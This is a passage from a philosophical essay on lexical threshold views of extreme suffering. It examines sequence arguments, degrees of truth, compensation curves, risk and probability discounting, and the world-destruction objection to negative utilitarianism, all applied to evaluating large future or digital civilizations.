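- **Weak inferiority:** some number of instances of one bad is worse than any number of instances of another.

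Knutsson calls relations of this kind "value lexicality", though he expects Rabinowicz to object that lexicality is a narrower idea. Mogensen's torture premise requires only weak inferiority, since it allows that ten billion tortured lives might be needed.

Even if torture is strongly inferior to discomfort, a sequence of pains can connect them without any pain in it being strongly inferior to its neighbour. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show this, contrary to what many people assume, with a deliberately artificial example. Adapted to pains, the example has three kinds of pain, and each further pain of the same kind adds half as much badness as the one before.

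| Kind of pain | One | Two | Three | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agony | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | Less than 10 |
| Severe pain | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | Less than 6 |
| Mild pain | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | Less than 4 |

One agony is worse than any number of mild pains, because the agony has a badness of 5 and the mild pains together never exceed 4. But three severe pains are worse than one agony, and three mild pains are worse than one severe pain. So neither agony nor severe pain is strongly inferior to the next milder kind of pain.

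There is still weak inferiority, because two agonies are worse than any number of severe pains, and two severe pains are worse than any number of mild ones. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that every finite sequence of this sort contains at least one such break if "at least as bad as" is complete and transitive.

In the proof, we compare three bads at a time. Suppose that a hundred agonies are worse than any number of mild pains. If they are also worse than any number of severe pains, the break is between agony and severe pain. If they aren't, some number of severe pains, say a million, is at least as bad as the hundred agonies. By transitivity, those million severe pains are worse than any number of mild pains, so the break is between severe and mild pain. In a longer sequence, we can repeat this reasoning until we find a break between two neighbours.

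In *Millian Superiorities* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz concluded that abrupt breaks are unavoidable but "less drastic than it has been suggested". In a later article, Cato points out that the gap between weak and strong superiority is key to these results.

In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) uses that gap to defend thresholds. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of seconds of a badly stubbed toe, but that one second of torment is not. We can go from a stubbed toe to one second of torment, then to two and three seconds, without any strong inferiority between neighbours. Vinding describes a similar view about whole lives, on which a certain number of extremely bad lives is worse than any number of mildly bad ones, because the total badness of the mild ones levels off.

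But Vinding's sequence jumps from a stubbed toe to torment. If we fill that gap with pains that are each barely noticeably worse than the last, enough of one of them must still be worse than any amount of the one just before it.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz see two responses to such a result. We can conclude that small worsenings never add up to a radical difference and give up the threshold, or we can keep it and accept that weak inferiority may hold between things that differ only slightly. They suggest that the choice may depend on the subject. If a good life includes achievements and other goods besides pleasure, they think we might not mind such breaks. But we might find it counterintuitive that enough pleasures of one intensity are better than any number of very slightly less intense pleasures. Pains are surely more like pleasures than like achievements in this respect, so the suggestion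 counts against a threshold based on intensity.

Settling for a weak break also means giving up separability. In the example, each extra mild pain matters less because other people already have mild pains. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if separability (which they call "Independence") holds, weak inferiority implies strong inferiority, so some single pain in the sequence is worse than any number of barely milder ones. Mogensen's proof of the threshold relies on separability, so people who accept the threshold because of his proof cannot settle for a weak break.

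Defenders of a threshold could soften it by giving up completeness, the assumption that any two amounts of pain are either equally bad or one is worse. A sequence of pains running from extreme to mild in small steps must still contain two neighbours such that no amount of the milder pain is worse than a certain amount of the stronger one. But the two may be incomparable, which is easier to believe than that the stronger pain is always worse.

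### If truth comes in degrees

These results assume that a statement such as "this pain is worse than that one" is either true or false. In *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, Knutsson (2021) asks what happens if statements can be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a balding man loses a hair, "he is bald" may become slightly truer. Similarly, it might be true to degree 0.98 that ten days at 490 degrees are at least as bad as one day at 500, and the same might hold for the comparison at each later step.

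Whether the objection still works depends on what transitivity means on this scale. A transitivity rule says how true "C is at least as bad as A" must be, given how true "B is at least as bad as A" and "C is at least as bad as B" are. The table applies three of the rules Knutsson considers to the 45 steps of the temperature sequence, supposing each step is true to degree 0.98. The last column assumes, as Knutsson does, that the degree to which "A is worse than C" is true equals 1 minus the degree to which "C is at least as bad as A" is true.

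| Rule for combining two steps | "10<sup>45</sup> days at 50°C are at least as bad as a day at 500°C" | "A day at 500°C is worse" |
|---|---|---|
| At least the lower of the two degrees | At least 0.98 | At most 0.02 |
| At least the product of the two | At least 0.40 | At most 0.60 |
| At least the sum of the two, minus 1 | At least 0.10 | At most 0.90 |

The critic's argument loses no force under the rule that takes the lower degree. Under the rule that subtracts 1, every step can be almost completely true while it is also nearly true that the day at 500 degrees is worse, because tiny shortfalls from complete truth add up over the sequence.

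Knutsson proves more general results about weak inferiority. If we combine degrees of truth by taking the lower one, some bad must be inferior to its neighbour to at least the degree that the first bad is inferior to the last. If we multiply them, this result is still guaranteed when it is completely true that the first bad is inferior to the last, but not when that claim is true only to a high degree. If we add them and subtract 1, the result isn't guaranteed even when that claim is completely true.

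He also gives an example with three bads in which the first is inferior to the third to degree 0.7, but the first is inferior to the second, and the second to the third, only to degree 0.5. Additional mild pains don't have to count for less. As their number grows, it becomes less true that a given amount of the worst bad outweighs them, but the degree never falls below a certain level. This view is more attractive than saying that a person's headache hardly matters because so many others have headaches.

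Knutsson finds the stronger rules implausible. If 100 headaches are hard to compare with 100 bouts of nausea, it might be a quarter true that the headaches are at least as bad as the nausea, and a quarter true that the nausea is at least as bad as 101 headaches. The rule that takes the lower of the two degrees then implies that it is at least a quarter true that 100 headaches are at least as bad as 101 headaches, which is plainly false. The product rule has a similar problem, but Knutsson thinks it might be acceptable if restricted to comparisons among different kinds of bads. He considers that restricted rule the critic's best hope, and calls his findings "partly good news and partly bad news" for thresholds.

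Defenders who use this reply still need to explain what a degree of truth is, and whether long sequences would still force an uncomfortably high degree of inferiority between some neighbours. Knutsson leaves both questions open. It is also unclear how to act on a partly true verdict. If it is true to degree 0.7 that the victim makes the one-victim civilization worse than nothing, its designers still need to know whether they may create it.

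### Bergman's compensation curve

Critics can also use a sequence to connect suffering that happiness can offset with suffering that it can't. This is the main objection to lexical threshold views in *against negative utilitarianism*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay.

In his 2025 essay, Bergman tried to answer this objection by denying that anything jumps at the threshold. He thinks that as suffering gets worse, the happiness needed to offset it rises more and more steeply, without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. He gives no formula, but a simple example would be a threshold at intensity 10, with suffering of intensity *s* needing s / (10 − s) units of happiness to offset it.

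| Intensity of suffering | Happiness needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99 |
| 9.999 | 9,999 |
| 10 or more | No amount is enough |

Bergman says the radical part of his view comes before the threshold, where offsetting some suffering already takes unimaginable numbers of happy lives. He admits that the threshold's exact location is somewhat arbitrary, since he can't explain why it should be at the intensity of cluster headaches and not slightly higher or lower.

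Bergman originally argued that if the happiness needed to offset suffering grows without bound as the suffering gets more intense, there must be a threshold beyond which no amount is enough. One commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow. If suffering of intensity *s* needed s<sup>2</sup> units of happiness, the requirement would grow without bound but be finite at every intensity. Bergman agreed that he had made a straightforward error. He still thinks a curve like his is the most natural way to reconcile his judgments that happiness can offset a paper cut but not decades of torture. But people who don't share his judgment about torture have no reason to accept the curve.

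The same commenter described a strange implication for pains below the threshold. Suppose we rank pains in levels, each ten times as bad as the one before. If offsetting a cluster headache took more than 10<sup>10,000,000,000</sup> happy lives, there would be over ten billion levels. We should then give everyone on Earth a headache at level 10,000,000,000 to spare one person a headache at level 10,000,000,010.

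Thornley's comment was more damaging. He compared two outcomes. The first contains suffering just below the threshold, with enough good to offset it. The second contains suffering just above the threshold, with *n* times as much good. Bergman has to prefer the first, however large *n* is. The extra good might be longer lives for an enormous number of people who would otherwise die young, or the relief of intense suffering that falls short of the threshold. Bergman's view requires us to give all of it up to avoid making one person's agony very slightly worse.

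The curve doesn't solve this problem. In the table, 9,999 units of happiness can offset suffering at 9.999, but no amount can offset suffering at 10. Another commenter objected that there is no *most intense* suffering that happiness can offset, because infinitely many levels lie between the threshold and any level below it. Thornley replied that infinitely many numbers also lie between 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, yet 1,000,001 is only slightly larger. But he acknowledged that it is hard to prove that welfare always changes in small steps, and he has a separate argument from risk that doesn't assume it.

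Another commenter argued that the threshold causes problems wherever Bergman sets it. Suppose it is very high, and someone will suffer beyond it for 70 years, after which a trillion humans and a trillion pigs will live happily. Bergman should be willing to shorten the 70 years by one hour even if that turned all two trillion happy lives into lives of suffering just below the threshold. This is like the mugger's bargain, but it also destroys vast happiness. If the threshold is low, perhaps at the suffering from a broken hip or that of a shrimp killed without being stunned, then sparing one shrimp would matter more than all the happiness in the world. In practice, Bergman's view would then hardly differ from classical negative utilitarianism.

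Bergman first answered that he was much surer about trades between torture and happiness than about trades between one kind of suffering and another, and that he would defer to whatever his ideal being chose. After thinking further, he moved away from both answers and wrote that he had shifted "nontrivially (though certainly not all the way)" towards thinking that he was wrong to believe that some suffering can't be offset. These objections don't undermine his separate claim that adding up welfare doesn't by itself commit anyone to offsetting.

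Bergman's remaining defence is that suffering just above the threshold may feel radically different from suffering just below it. He accepts that if small physical changes always make only small differences to how suffering feels, Thornley's case more or less disproves his claim. So he needs a sudden change in how suffering feels, although he had introduced the curve to avoid any sudden jump. The commenter who imagined the two trillion lives replied that Bergman must now give a positive reason to believe this change occurs. His refusal of the torture trade is not enough, because it is equally consistent with a finite requirement.

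### Very brief agony

The same problem arises if we vary how long the agony lasts. If an hour of it is beyond the threshold and a microsecond is not, we can get from one to the other in 3.6 billion steps of a microsecond each. One of those steps, or some vague range of them, must cross the threshold.

Bergman, who was unsure about a few microseconds of agony, suggests that our intuitions about such cases may mislead us because pain takes time to develop. A nanosecond with your hand on a hot frying pan probably doesn't feel like a nanosecond from the middle of an hour with your hand there. We can allow for this difference between stimulus and experience by imagining a moment of agony at full intensity. Even then, Bergman still has the sense that a very short duration makes a difference.

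If duration makes no difference, even a moment of agony crosses the threshold. One of Bergman's critics pointed out that the largest amounts of extreme suffering might then occur in huge numbers of small creatures, such as fish, shrimp and flies, that feel a few seconds of intense pain. Preventing that pain could take priority over nearly everything else.

Defenders can avoid that by requiring a minimum duration, as in Vinding's example of three seconds of torment. Vinding notes that they may count the seconds wherever they occur, or only when one individual suffers them without a break. If only unbroken suffering counts, the makers of a digital civilization could divide an hour of torture among 3,600 minds that each exist for one second, and none would be beyond the threshold. Few people would think this made the torture acceptable. If seconds count wherever they occur, the verdict on a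 second of torment again depends on what happens in other galaxies.

These doubts about duration don't affect the verdict on the one-victim civilization, because its victim suffers for a whole life. Someone can be unsure where the threshold is and still be sure that the victim is far beyond it.

### How strong the objection is

Given ordinary logic, transitivity and completeness, the sequence objection shows that anyone who believes in a threshold must also believe that enough of some pain is worse than any amount of a barely milder pain. It doesn't show that a threshold is incoherent. Vinding replies that rejecting thresholds isn't plausible by default either, because many people find it even harder to believe that enough mild discomfort could be worse than a full day of intense suffering.

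Someone who finds both claims hard to believe seems to have better reason to reject the one about neighbouring pains. We can compare two pains that feel almost the same, and nothing about them suggests why the number of sufferers should stop mattering. Torture and discomfort are harder to compare, because they differ vastly in intensity and the numbers involved are too large to imagine. This is a reason to doubt that there is a threshold, but it doesn't prove that there isn't one.

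Someone who gives up the threshold can still condemn the one-victim civilization by giving suffering a large enough finite weight. Thornley offers this approach as an alternative to Bergman's view. It doesn't require any pain in the sequence to be worse than any number of slightly milder ones.

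## Whether any real civilization could meet the condition

The designers of a real successor civilization would never have to decide whether to build one with exactly one victim, because they would not know in advance how many victims it would have. They would know only that each mind had some risk of becoming a victim. If a single life of extreme suffering disqualifies a civilization, the designers need to know how small that risk must be and what to do if they can't make it zero.

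### The arithmetic of scale

The estimate of 10<sup>28</sup> future people that Mogensen cites comes from Toby Newberry's *How Many Lives Does the Future Hold?* (2021). It is an expected number, an average over possible futures weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose each of these people has a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of a life of torture. This would be a very good record. About a hundred billion people have lived so far, so at that rate we would expect one such life in a billion repetitions of human history. But among 10<sup>28</sup> lives we would expect 100 million lives of torture. The expected number falls below one only if the chance is under one in 10<sup>28</sup>. If the risks are independent, a chance of one in 10<sup>28</sup> per life gives only a 37 per cent chance of no victims, and a 99 per cent chance of no victims requires a risk of about one in 10<sup>30</sup> per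 life.

If a future of 10<sup>28</sup> lives had the same proportion of victims as the one-victim civilization, it would contain 10<sup>16</sup> victims, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

The condition is even harder to meet if, like Vinding, we count moments of unbearable suffering instead of whole lives. An 80-year life contains about 42 million minutes, so we could expect less than one minute of unbearable suffering among 10<sup>28</sup> such lives only if the chance of it in any given minute were below about one in 4 × 10<sup>35</sup>.

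These figures assume that each life faces a separate risk. Digital minds might instead share a design that makes extreme suffering impossible unless the designers have made a mistake. Suppose there is a one in a million chance of a mistake that would ruin one life in a billion. Then there would very probably be no victims, although the expected number among 10<sup>28</sup> lives is ten trillion. So a real civilization could turn out to have no victims, but its designers could not know this in advance, because nobody can reduce the chance of their own error to one in 10<sup>28</sup>.

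### When any chance counts

Nebel's worry about risk applies to extreme suffering too. Preventing such suffering could take priority when there is any chance of a victim, only when a victim is certain, or above some probability in between. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that none of these options works. Requiring certainty would make the condition useless, because even a civilization with 100 million expected victims would pass.

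Bergman accepts that any chance of extreme suffering counts. Huemer thinks that counting any chance makes absolute prohibitions absurd. If any chance of breaking a promise makes an act wrong, and any act might break a promise you have forgotten, then every act is wrong. Bergman avoids that result because he ranks outcomes rather than prohibiting kinds of act. At least one available act always carries the least expected extreme suffering, even if others tie with it, and he can recommend that act.

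But the ranking then decides almost every choice, however small. If you prefer pistachio ice cream to vanilla, your taste matters only when the trips to the two stands carry exactly equal risks, which is almost never the case. Bergman could reply that we can't tell which way such tiny differences go, or that people who enjoy life are better at preventing suffering. The second reply might justify choosing pistachio, but only because your enjoyment helps you prevent suffering in others.

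### The continuity axiom

Anyone who refuses to accept even the smallest chance of extreme suffering in exchange for happiness has to reject continuity, the axiom of expected utility theory that Bergman gives up. In that theory, an option's value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This gamble can be written *p*A + (1 − *p*)C, where *p* is the chance of A and lies strictly between 0 and 1.

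*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) gives the example of driving to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend with a headache. If a death is ten million times as bad as the headache, a drive with a 1 in 10 million chance of a death is as good as staying at home. If a death is worse than that, a smaller chance makes the options equal. But for somebody who thinks a death is worse than any number of headaches, no chance makes them equal, because the drive is better than staying at home if the risk is zero and worse if there is any risk at all.

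Treating a death as infinitely bad is a poor way to represent this priority. Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines have a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a tiny chance of killing the patient. Any fraction of infinity is still infinite, so all three count as equally bad, and no better than letting the patient die.

Pairs of numbers like Bergman's solve this problem. If we drop continuity and keep the other axioms, we can calculate an expected value for each number separately and compare the results in dictionary order. The medicines then score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and something very close to (0, 0), so the doctor should choose the last. Similarly, Bergman can prefer a civilization with a one in a billion chance of a victim to one with a one in a million chance. His view is coherent and gives definite guidance, although taken alone it seems to favour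 having no future.

### When small chances may be ignored

Most people ignore the risk of driving to the pharmacy. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls ignoring small risks "discounting" and lists many philosophers who discuss it as a way for absolute moral theories to handle risk. Mogensen also cites Petra Kosonen's *Discounting small probabilities solves the intrapersonal addition paradox* (2021) among works on adapting lexical views to risk. Someone who believes in a threshold could say that designers may ignore any chance of extreme suffering below, say, one in a million.

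Huemer objects that risks small enough to ignore add up. In a blog post based on his paper, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, he supposes that a court may punish a defendant only if the chance of innocence is at most 5 per cent. If the court convicts two people who each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, each conviction is allowed. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96<sup>2</sup>, or 7.84 per cent, so the two convictions together are forbidden. Huemer thinks that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it must be right to do both.

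The same thing happens with minds, but on a much larger scale. In this table, each mind has a one in a billion chance of a life of torture, and designers may ignore chances below one in a million.

| Minds created | Chance of at least one victim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 million | About 1 in a thousand |
| 1 billion | About 63% |
| 1 trillion | Practically certain, with 1,000 victims expected |

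Considered alone, every one of the trillion decisions to create a mind is a thousand times safer than it needs to be.

Defenders can reply that the limit applies to a whole series of acts. Huemer answers that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, the chance that they had convicted at least one innocent person would far exceed the limit after millions of trials.

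It is also unclear whose acts count as part of the series. If everyone's acts count, each new trial raises the standard of proof for the next, and each new mind makes it harder to justify creating another. If only one's own acts count, first-time jurors could convict someone who is 95 per cent likely to be guilty, while jurors who took a 4 per cent risk in an earlier trial would need 99 per cent. Companies could then divide a civilization among themselves so that each stayed below the limit.

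Smith describes a related problem. Your friend has a headache, and you have ten million identical pills, one of them deadly and the rest painkillers. If you may ignore chances below 1 in 5 million, you may apparently give your friend a pill. But your friend is just as unlikely to get any other particular pill. If we count each pill as a separate possibility, every possibility is unlikely enough to ignore, and ignoring them all leaves nothing to base a decision on.

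So the verdict depends on how we group the possibilities. In a future of 10<sup>28</sup> lives with a one in 10<sup>20</sup> risk each, any given mind has a negligible chance of being a victim, but it is practically certain that at least one will be. Someone who objects to the civilization containing any victim at all has to consider the risk across all those lives, so discounting small probabilities doesn't help.

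Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable. Drawing the deadly pill is improbable but no more abnormal than drawing any other. On this approach, designers probably couldn't ignore torment that arises in the ordinary running of their system, however rarely, but they might be able to ignore torment that would require several sound safeguards to fail at once. This is a better guide to what designers should be held responsible for, but many abnormal events will happen in a huge civilization, and their victims will suffer just as much as the victims of normal ones.

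Ignoring a risk can also leave people unprepared for it. In Smith's example, an act has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 99 per cent, 0.99 per cent and 0.01 per cent. If we ignore chances below 0.1 per cent, we ignore the last outcome. But if we then learn that the first hasn't happened, the chance of the last rises to 1 per cent. Designers who had ignored the possibility of tormented minds might start planning for it only after their main safeguard had failed.

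### A ceiling on lesser goods

A theory can also keep continuity and count every chance. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that people who would save one life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory if they put a ceiling on the total value of preventing headaches.

In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) illustrates this with a choice between two charities. Saving a life is worth 10, and curing any number of headaches is worth less than 10. One charity distributes mosquito nets that are almost all defective, so a donation has a 1 per cent chance of saving a life and an expected value of 0.1. The other is certain to cure many headaches, which is worth about 5. We should give to the headache charity, even though curing any number of headaches would not outweigh a life we were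 certain to save.

We can similarly let all the happiness in a civilization be worth at most 1, and each life of torture −2. One certain victim then makes any civilization worse than nothing, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of one lowers its expected value by only 0.002. The ice cream example is no longer a problem, because a pleasure can outweigh a minuscule chance of torture.

However, this doesn't make large civilizations acceptable. At −2 each, 100 million expected victims lower the total by 200 million, and happiness can add at most 1. A civilization of a trillion minds would be better than nothing only if each mind's chance of being a victim were below one in two trillion.

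Lee-Stronach also admits that the approach has its own difficulty with repeated choices. Suppose you have cured many headaches and receive another $1,000 to give away. If the earlier cures count towards the ceiling, further cures are worth only about 0.001, so you should now give to the charity with the defective nets. If the count starts afresh with each choice, you should cure headaches again, but you could do more good with the same money by giving it in instalments. Designers could likewise make the same happy population more valuable by creating it a little at a time. If everyone's past acts count instead, the value of curing a headache today depends on all the headaches people have cured throughout history.

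### Thornley's dilemma

Scale also matters for people untroubled by risk. A threshold requires a break between two nearly identical lives. In a small population, perhaps nobody lives close to the threshold, but among 10<sup>28</sup> varied lives, many probably would.

In his published paper, Thornley applies the sequence argument to whole lives, starting with an awful life and adding one second of pleasure at a time until it is barely bad. If any two populations can be compared, one life at the break is worse than any number of lives with just one more second of pleasure. If some can't be compared, a large enough number of the slightly better lives is incomparable with that one life, but no number of them is worse.

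Thornley thinks this kind of incomparability is strange, even though it sounds milder. Normally, we can get past incomparability by adding more of what matters. A job of 40 hours a week is worse than one of 39 hours and 59 minutes at the same salary. A pay rise might make the two jobs incomparable, and a bigger one would make the 40-hour job better. With the lives, adding more of them never gets us past the incomparability. Designers could spare one mind a life just beyond the break by condemning 10<sup>28</sup> minds to lives one second better, and this would never be the worse choice.

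Thornley then argues that Archimedeans face a similar dilemma. Adding pain one second at a time can turn a turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows into one that is bad overall. Archimedeans agree that any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones. So if we can always compare populations, at some step one life is better than any number of lives that each have one more second of pain. If we can't always compare them, there must be some population that is not worse than a wonderful one and not better than a terrible one, however wonderful and terrible those are.

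Archimedeans can say that this break is just the point where lives stop being good. Thornley replies that the lives on either side are still almost identical. But the dilemma for lexical views seems to give somewhat more reason to prefer Archimedean ones than he allows. The distinction between good and bad explains a break at zero, and nearly everyone needs that break. Believers in a threshold need a second break, among bad lives, and they have no equally simple explanation for it.

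They might deny that tiny changes in a life always make tiny differences to its welfare. But Thornley (2021) argues that this reply doesn't help when outcomes are uncertain. He proves that every way of ranking uncertain prospects for populations has at least one counterintuitive implication, even without assuming that welfare changes in small steps. His result applies to Archimedean views too.

### Other ways to state the condition

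Someone who finds a ban on all extreme suffering too strict for a real civilization could replace it with a cap on the number of victims, a cap on the rate, or a duty to prevent and relieve extreme suffering. The table shows roughly how safe each of 10<sup>28</sup> lives would have to be if the risks to each are independent.

| Condition | Victims allowed | Highest chance per life |
|---|---|---|
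| No victims, with 99% confidence | None | 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> |
| At most a million victims | 10<sup>6</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> |
| At most ten billion victims | 10<sup>10</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> |
| At most one victim per trillion lives | 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> |
| A duty to prevent and relieve | No fixed number | As low as the duty requires |

The ban fully expresses the original objection and makes sense as an aim. But it fails as an advance test if designers must be certain of passing, because no civilization would qualify, including a continued human one. If 99 per cent confidence is enough, Huemer's problem returns, because a hundred separate civilizations that each just meet that standard have only about a 37 per cent chance of all being free of victims.

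A cap on the number of victims is less demanding, though even a cap of ten billion requires extraordinary safety. A cap also conflicts with many people's reason for objecting, since someone who rejects Omelas because of what one child goes through has no reason to overlook the first million victims. And if the cap is a million, two civilizations with 600,000 victims each would pass separately but fail if they merged, even though nobody's life would have changed.

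A cap on the rate works best for large populations, because the number of victims it allows grows with the population. But a civilization that exceeds the cap can comply without helping anyone. A cap of one victim per trillion minds allows ten victims among ten trillion minds. If the civilization had 100 victims, it could meet the cap by adding 90 trillion happy minds, which is a form of offsetting.

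The rate does matter to each individual, who might reasonably accept a one in a trillion risk of torment for a long and happy life. This suggests capping the risk that anyone may impose on a particular individual. Huemer tests a cap of 10 per cent by comparing two acts with enormous benefits. One has a 10.1 per cent chance of torturing one person. The other randomly picks one of ten groups, each of a million people, and tortures everyone in it. The cap forbids the first act but allows the second, because each person's risk in the second is exactly 10 per cent, even though a million people are certain to be tortured.

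A duty to prevent and relieve extreme suffering concerns what the civilization does, so its members can fulfil it however many victims there turn out to be. The duty naturally includes never knowingly creating a victim. Huemer objects to a similar rule about punishing the innocent, since anyone who runs a criminal justice system knows that it will punish some innocent people. One of his readers replies that this is different from knowingly punishing an innocent person, just as knowing that some of your beliefs are false is different from knowingly believing something false. The reply is reasonable as a point about blame. It would excuse the makers of a vast civilization who expect victims but can't tell which minds they will be, but not the makers of the one-victim civilization if they had picked out the victim beforehand.

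It is harder to say how much the duty requires. If it has no limit, it again gives suffering absolute priority, and the civilization would have to spend everything it could on reducing a risk of one in 10<sup>28</sup> to one in 10<sup>29</sup>. If the limit is a fixed probability, the problem is that risks add up here too. For example, if a safeguard is compulsory only when it has at least a 1 per cent chance of sparing a victim, two safeguards with a 0.9 per cent chance each are optional when considered separately but compulsory when considered together, because their combined chance is above 1 per cent.

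A more workable limit is how much the flourishing minds must sacrifice to find and relieve victims. They would have to give up luxuries, but not their lives or anything else comparable to what the victims suffer. This duty is vague, but real civilizations of any size could fulfil it. By this standard, we would condemn the citizens of Omelas if they could free the child with little sacrifice, but not a civilization that had fulfilled the duty and still contained 100 million victims whom nobody could reach. People who object to how victims are treated can accept that result, but the duty does not address the concern of people who object to the suffering itself.

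## Whether a threshold implies that everything should be extinguished

A very large successor civilization would almost certainly contain victims of extreme suffering, and so would a long human future. If no amount of happiness can make up for even one victim's suffering, the best future seems to be an empty one. Many philosophers find this conclusion so absurd or dangerous that they reject any view that leads to it.

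### From Hedenius to Ord

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the objection against his own theory in 1955. In a passage that Knutsson translates, Hedenius writes that he cannot see how beauty, great thoughts or other people's happiness could counterbalance the worst things in life, such as the fate of a child slowly tormented to death. He also held that an act is our duty if and only if it has better effects than anything else we could do. Petersson (2009), in *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi*, explains that Hedenius treated ordinary moral rules as rules of thumb and thought even the rule against murder only approximately right. On these premises, anyone who could painlessly end all life would apparently have a duty to do so. Yet Hedenius also thought that we must reject a norm if it has inhuman consequences, and a duty to kill everyone is surely an inhuman consequence.

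Ord writes that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Hedenius at least came close, because he thought that nothing could make up for the worst suffering, but he also counted friendship, love, freedom and beauty as good.

Three years later, R. N. Smart (1958) made a similar objection to Popper in *Negative Utilitarianism*. He imagined a ruler who can end all human life instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive is certain to suffer at some point if they go on living, so a negative utilitarian would have to say that the ruler has a duty to kill them. Smart thought we would call this wicked, and that ordinary utilitarians could explain why, since it would destroy happiness. Popper had also proposed that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and the ruler might seem to violate both principles. Smart replied that tyranny is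 bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and here nobody would be left to suffer it.

According to Ord, Popper conceded that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were a criterion of right action, but he had meant the principle only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy.

*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) calls this the most common argument against negative utilitarianism and lists philosophers who have endorsed it, including Smart's brother J. J. C. Smart, Ord in 2013 and, apparently, Tännsjö in 2015. Ord mentions it mainly against the view that we should simply minimise suffering. His main argument against the lexical threshold view is the one about small steps from agony to pinpricks.

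### The objection to a threshold

Mogensen nevertheless thinks that apparent support for extinction is the greatest cost of accepting the lexical threshold view. The argument is short:

1. Some lives are so bad that adding even one of them makes things worse, however many good lives we add with it.
2. If new people keep coming into existence, at least one of them will almost certainly have such a life.
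3. So it would be better if nobody ever came into existence again.

Unlike a classical negative utilitarian, someone who believes in a threshold could welcome a future that contained only mild pains. But some people will almost certainly be tortured in the actual future, so this difference offers little reassurance.

People who reject thresholds can face the same problem. Many believe that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy life makes it neither better nor worse. For them too, a single miserable life among billions of future happy ones seems enough to make extinction better, if we ignore extinction's effects on people already alive.

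### Knutsson's five cases

Knutsson accepts that negative utilitarianism implies it could be right to kill everyone. He argues that total utilitarianism, which he calls traditional utilitarianism, has implications that are at least as objectionable. He sets out five cases in which someone can kill everyone, and the killing is painless in at least the first three. The last column of the table shows how a consequentialist would judge each case if they believed in a threshold but otherwise weighed happiness against suffering as total utilitarians do.

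| Case | Result of killing everyone | Theory that approves, according to Knutsson | Consequentialist with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | No more humans, or no more sentient life on Earth | Negative utilitarianism | Approves if anyone would otherwise suffer beyond the threshold |
| Paradise with Suffering | A paradise ends before some suffering, possibly mild and brief, can occur | Negative utilitarianism | Approves only if that suffering would be beyond the threshold |
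| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | A future with more suffering than happiness never happens | Total utilitarianism | Approves |
| Suboptimal Earth | New beings, such as sentient machines, replace us and have slightly more welfare in total | Total utilitarianism | Approves if extreme suffering would not increase |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Beings with slightly more welfare in total replace the inhabitants of a paradise without suffering | Total utilitarianism | Approves if the new beings would not suffer extremely |

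J. J. C. Smart claimed that a classical utilitarian could favour destroying the world only if they were as pessimistic as Schopenhauer, who thought that sentient beings are mostly miserable. The thought experiment Suboptimal Paradise is a counterexample. Nobody in it is miserable, but classical utilitarianism still implies that the inhabitants have to die, only because others could be slightly happier in their place.

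If neither paradise contains any suffering and the killing is painless, classical negative utilitarianism permits killing everyone, because killing them and leaving them alone lead to equally little suffering. The theory therefore avoids the problem less fully than the table suggests, although total utilitarianism goes further and makes the killing a duty.

A consequentialist with a threshold is in a worse position than either. This person counts happiness when two outcomes contain equal extreme suffering, so the cases about replacement apply as well as the cases about elimination.

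### Whether total utilitarianism does any better

Total utilitarians could say that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson answers that nobody has explained how to count possible situations. In some situations, only total utilitarians would approve of killing everyone, such as when a much larger population would replace us whose suffering exceeds ours but whose happiness exceeds ours by even more.

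He also thinks that killing to prevent harm is generally easier to justify than killing to create benefits, for example when a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill, or when we put down an injured animal. This is a real difference, but the examples don't support killing everyone. The officer shoots the attacker, and the animal that dies is the one in pain. Most people who would die in Elimination are neither attacking anyone nor in agony, so they are more like the healthy person whose surgeon kills him for his organs.

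Utilitarians often say that killing would hardly ever have the best results in practice, and that good people should develop a character that rules it out. Knutsson points out that negative utilitarians can say the same. This reply doesn't help either theory much, since both still imply that killing would be right whenever it did have the best results.

The parallel is weaker when the theories are applied to the future we expect. Someone who believes in a threshold would prefer an empty future to one with even a single victim. A total utilitarian who expects more happiness than suffering would prefer the expected future to an empty one. Knutsson, however, argues that most sentient beings now fare badly. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7 but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, rating them 3 and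 −8. If such lives are typical and will continue, total utilitarians may also have to prefer an empty future. But that depends on the facts about animals and on whether future generations can improve their lives.

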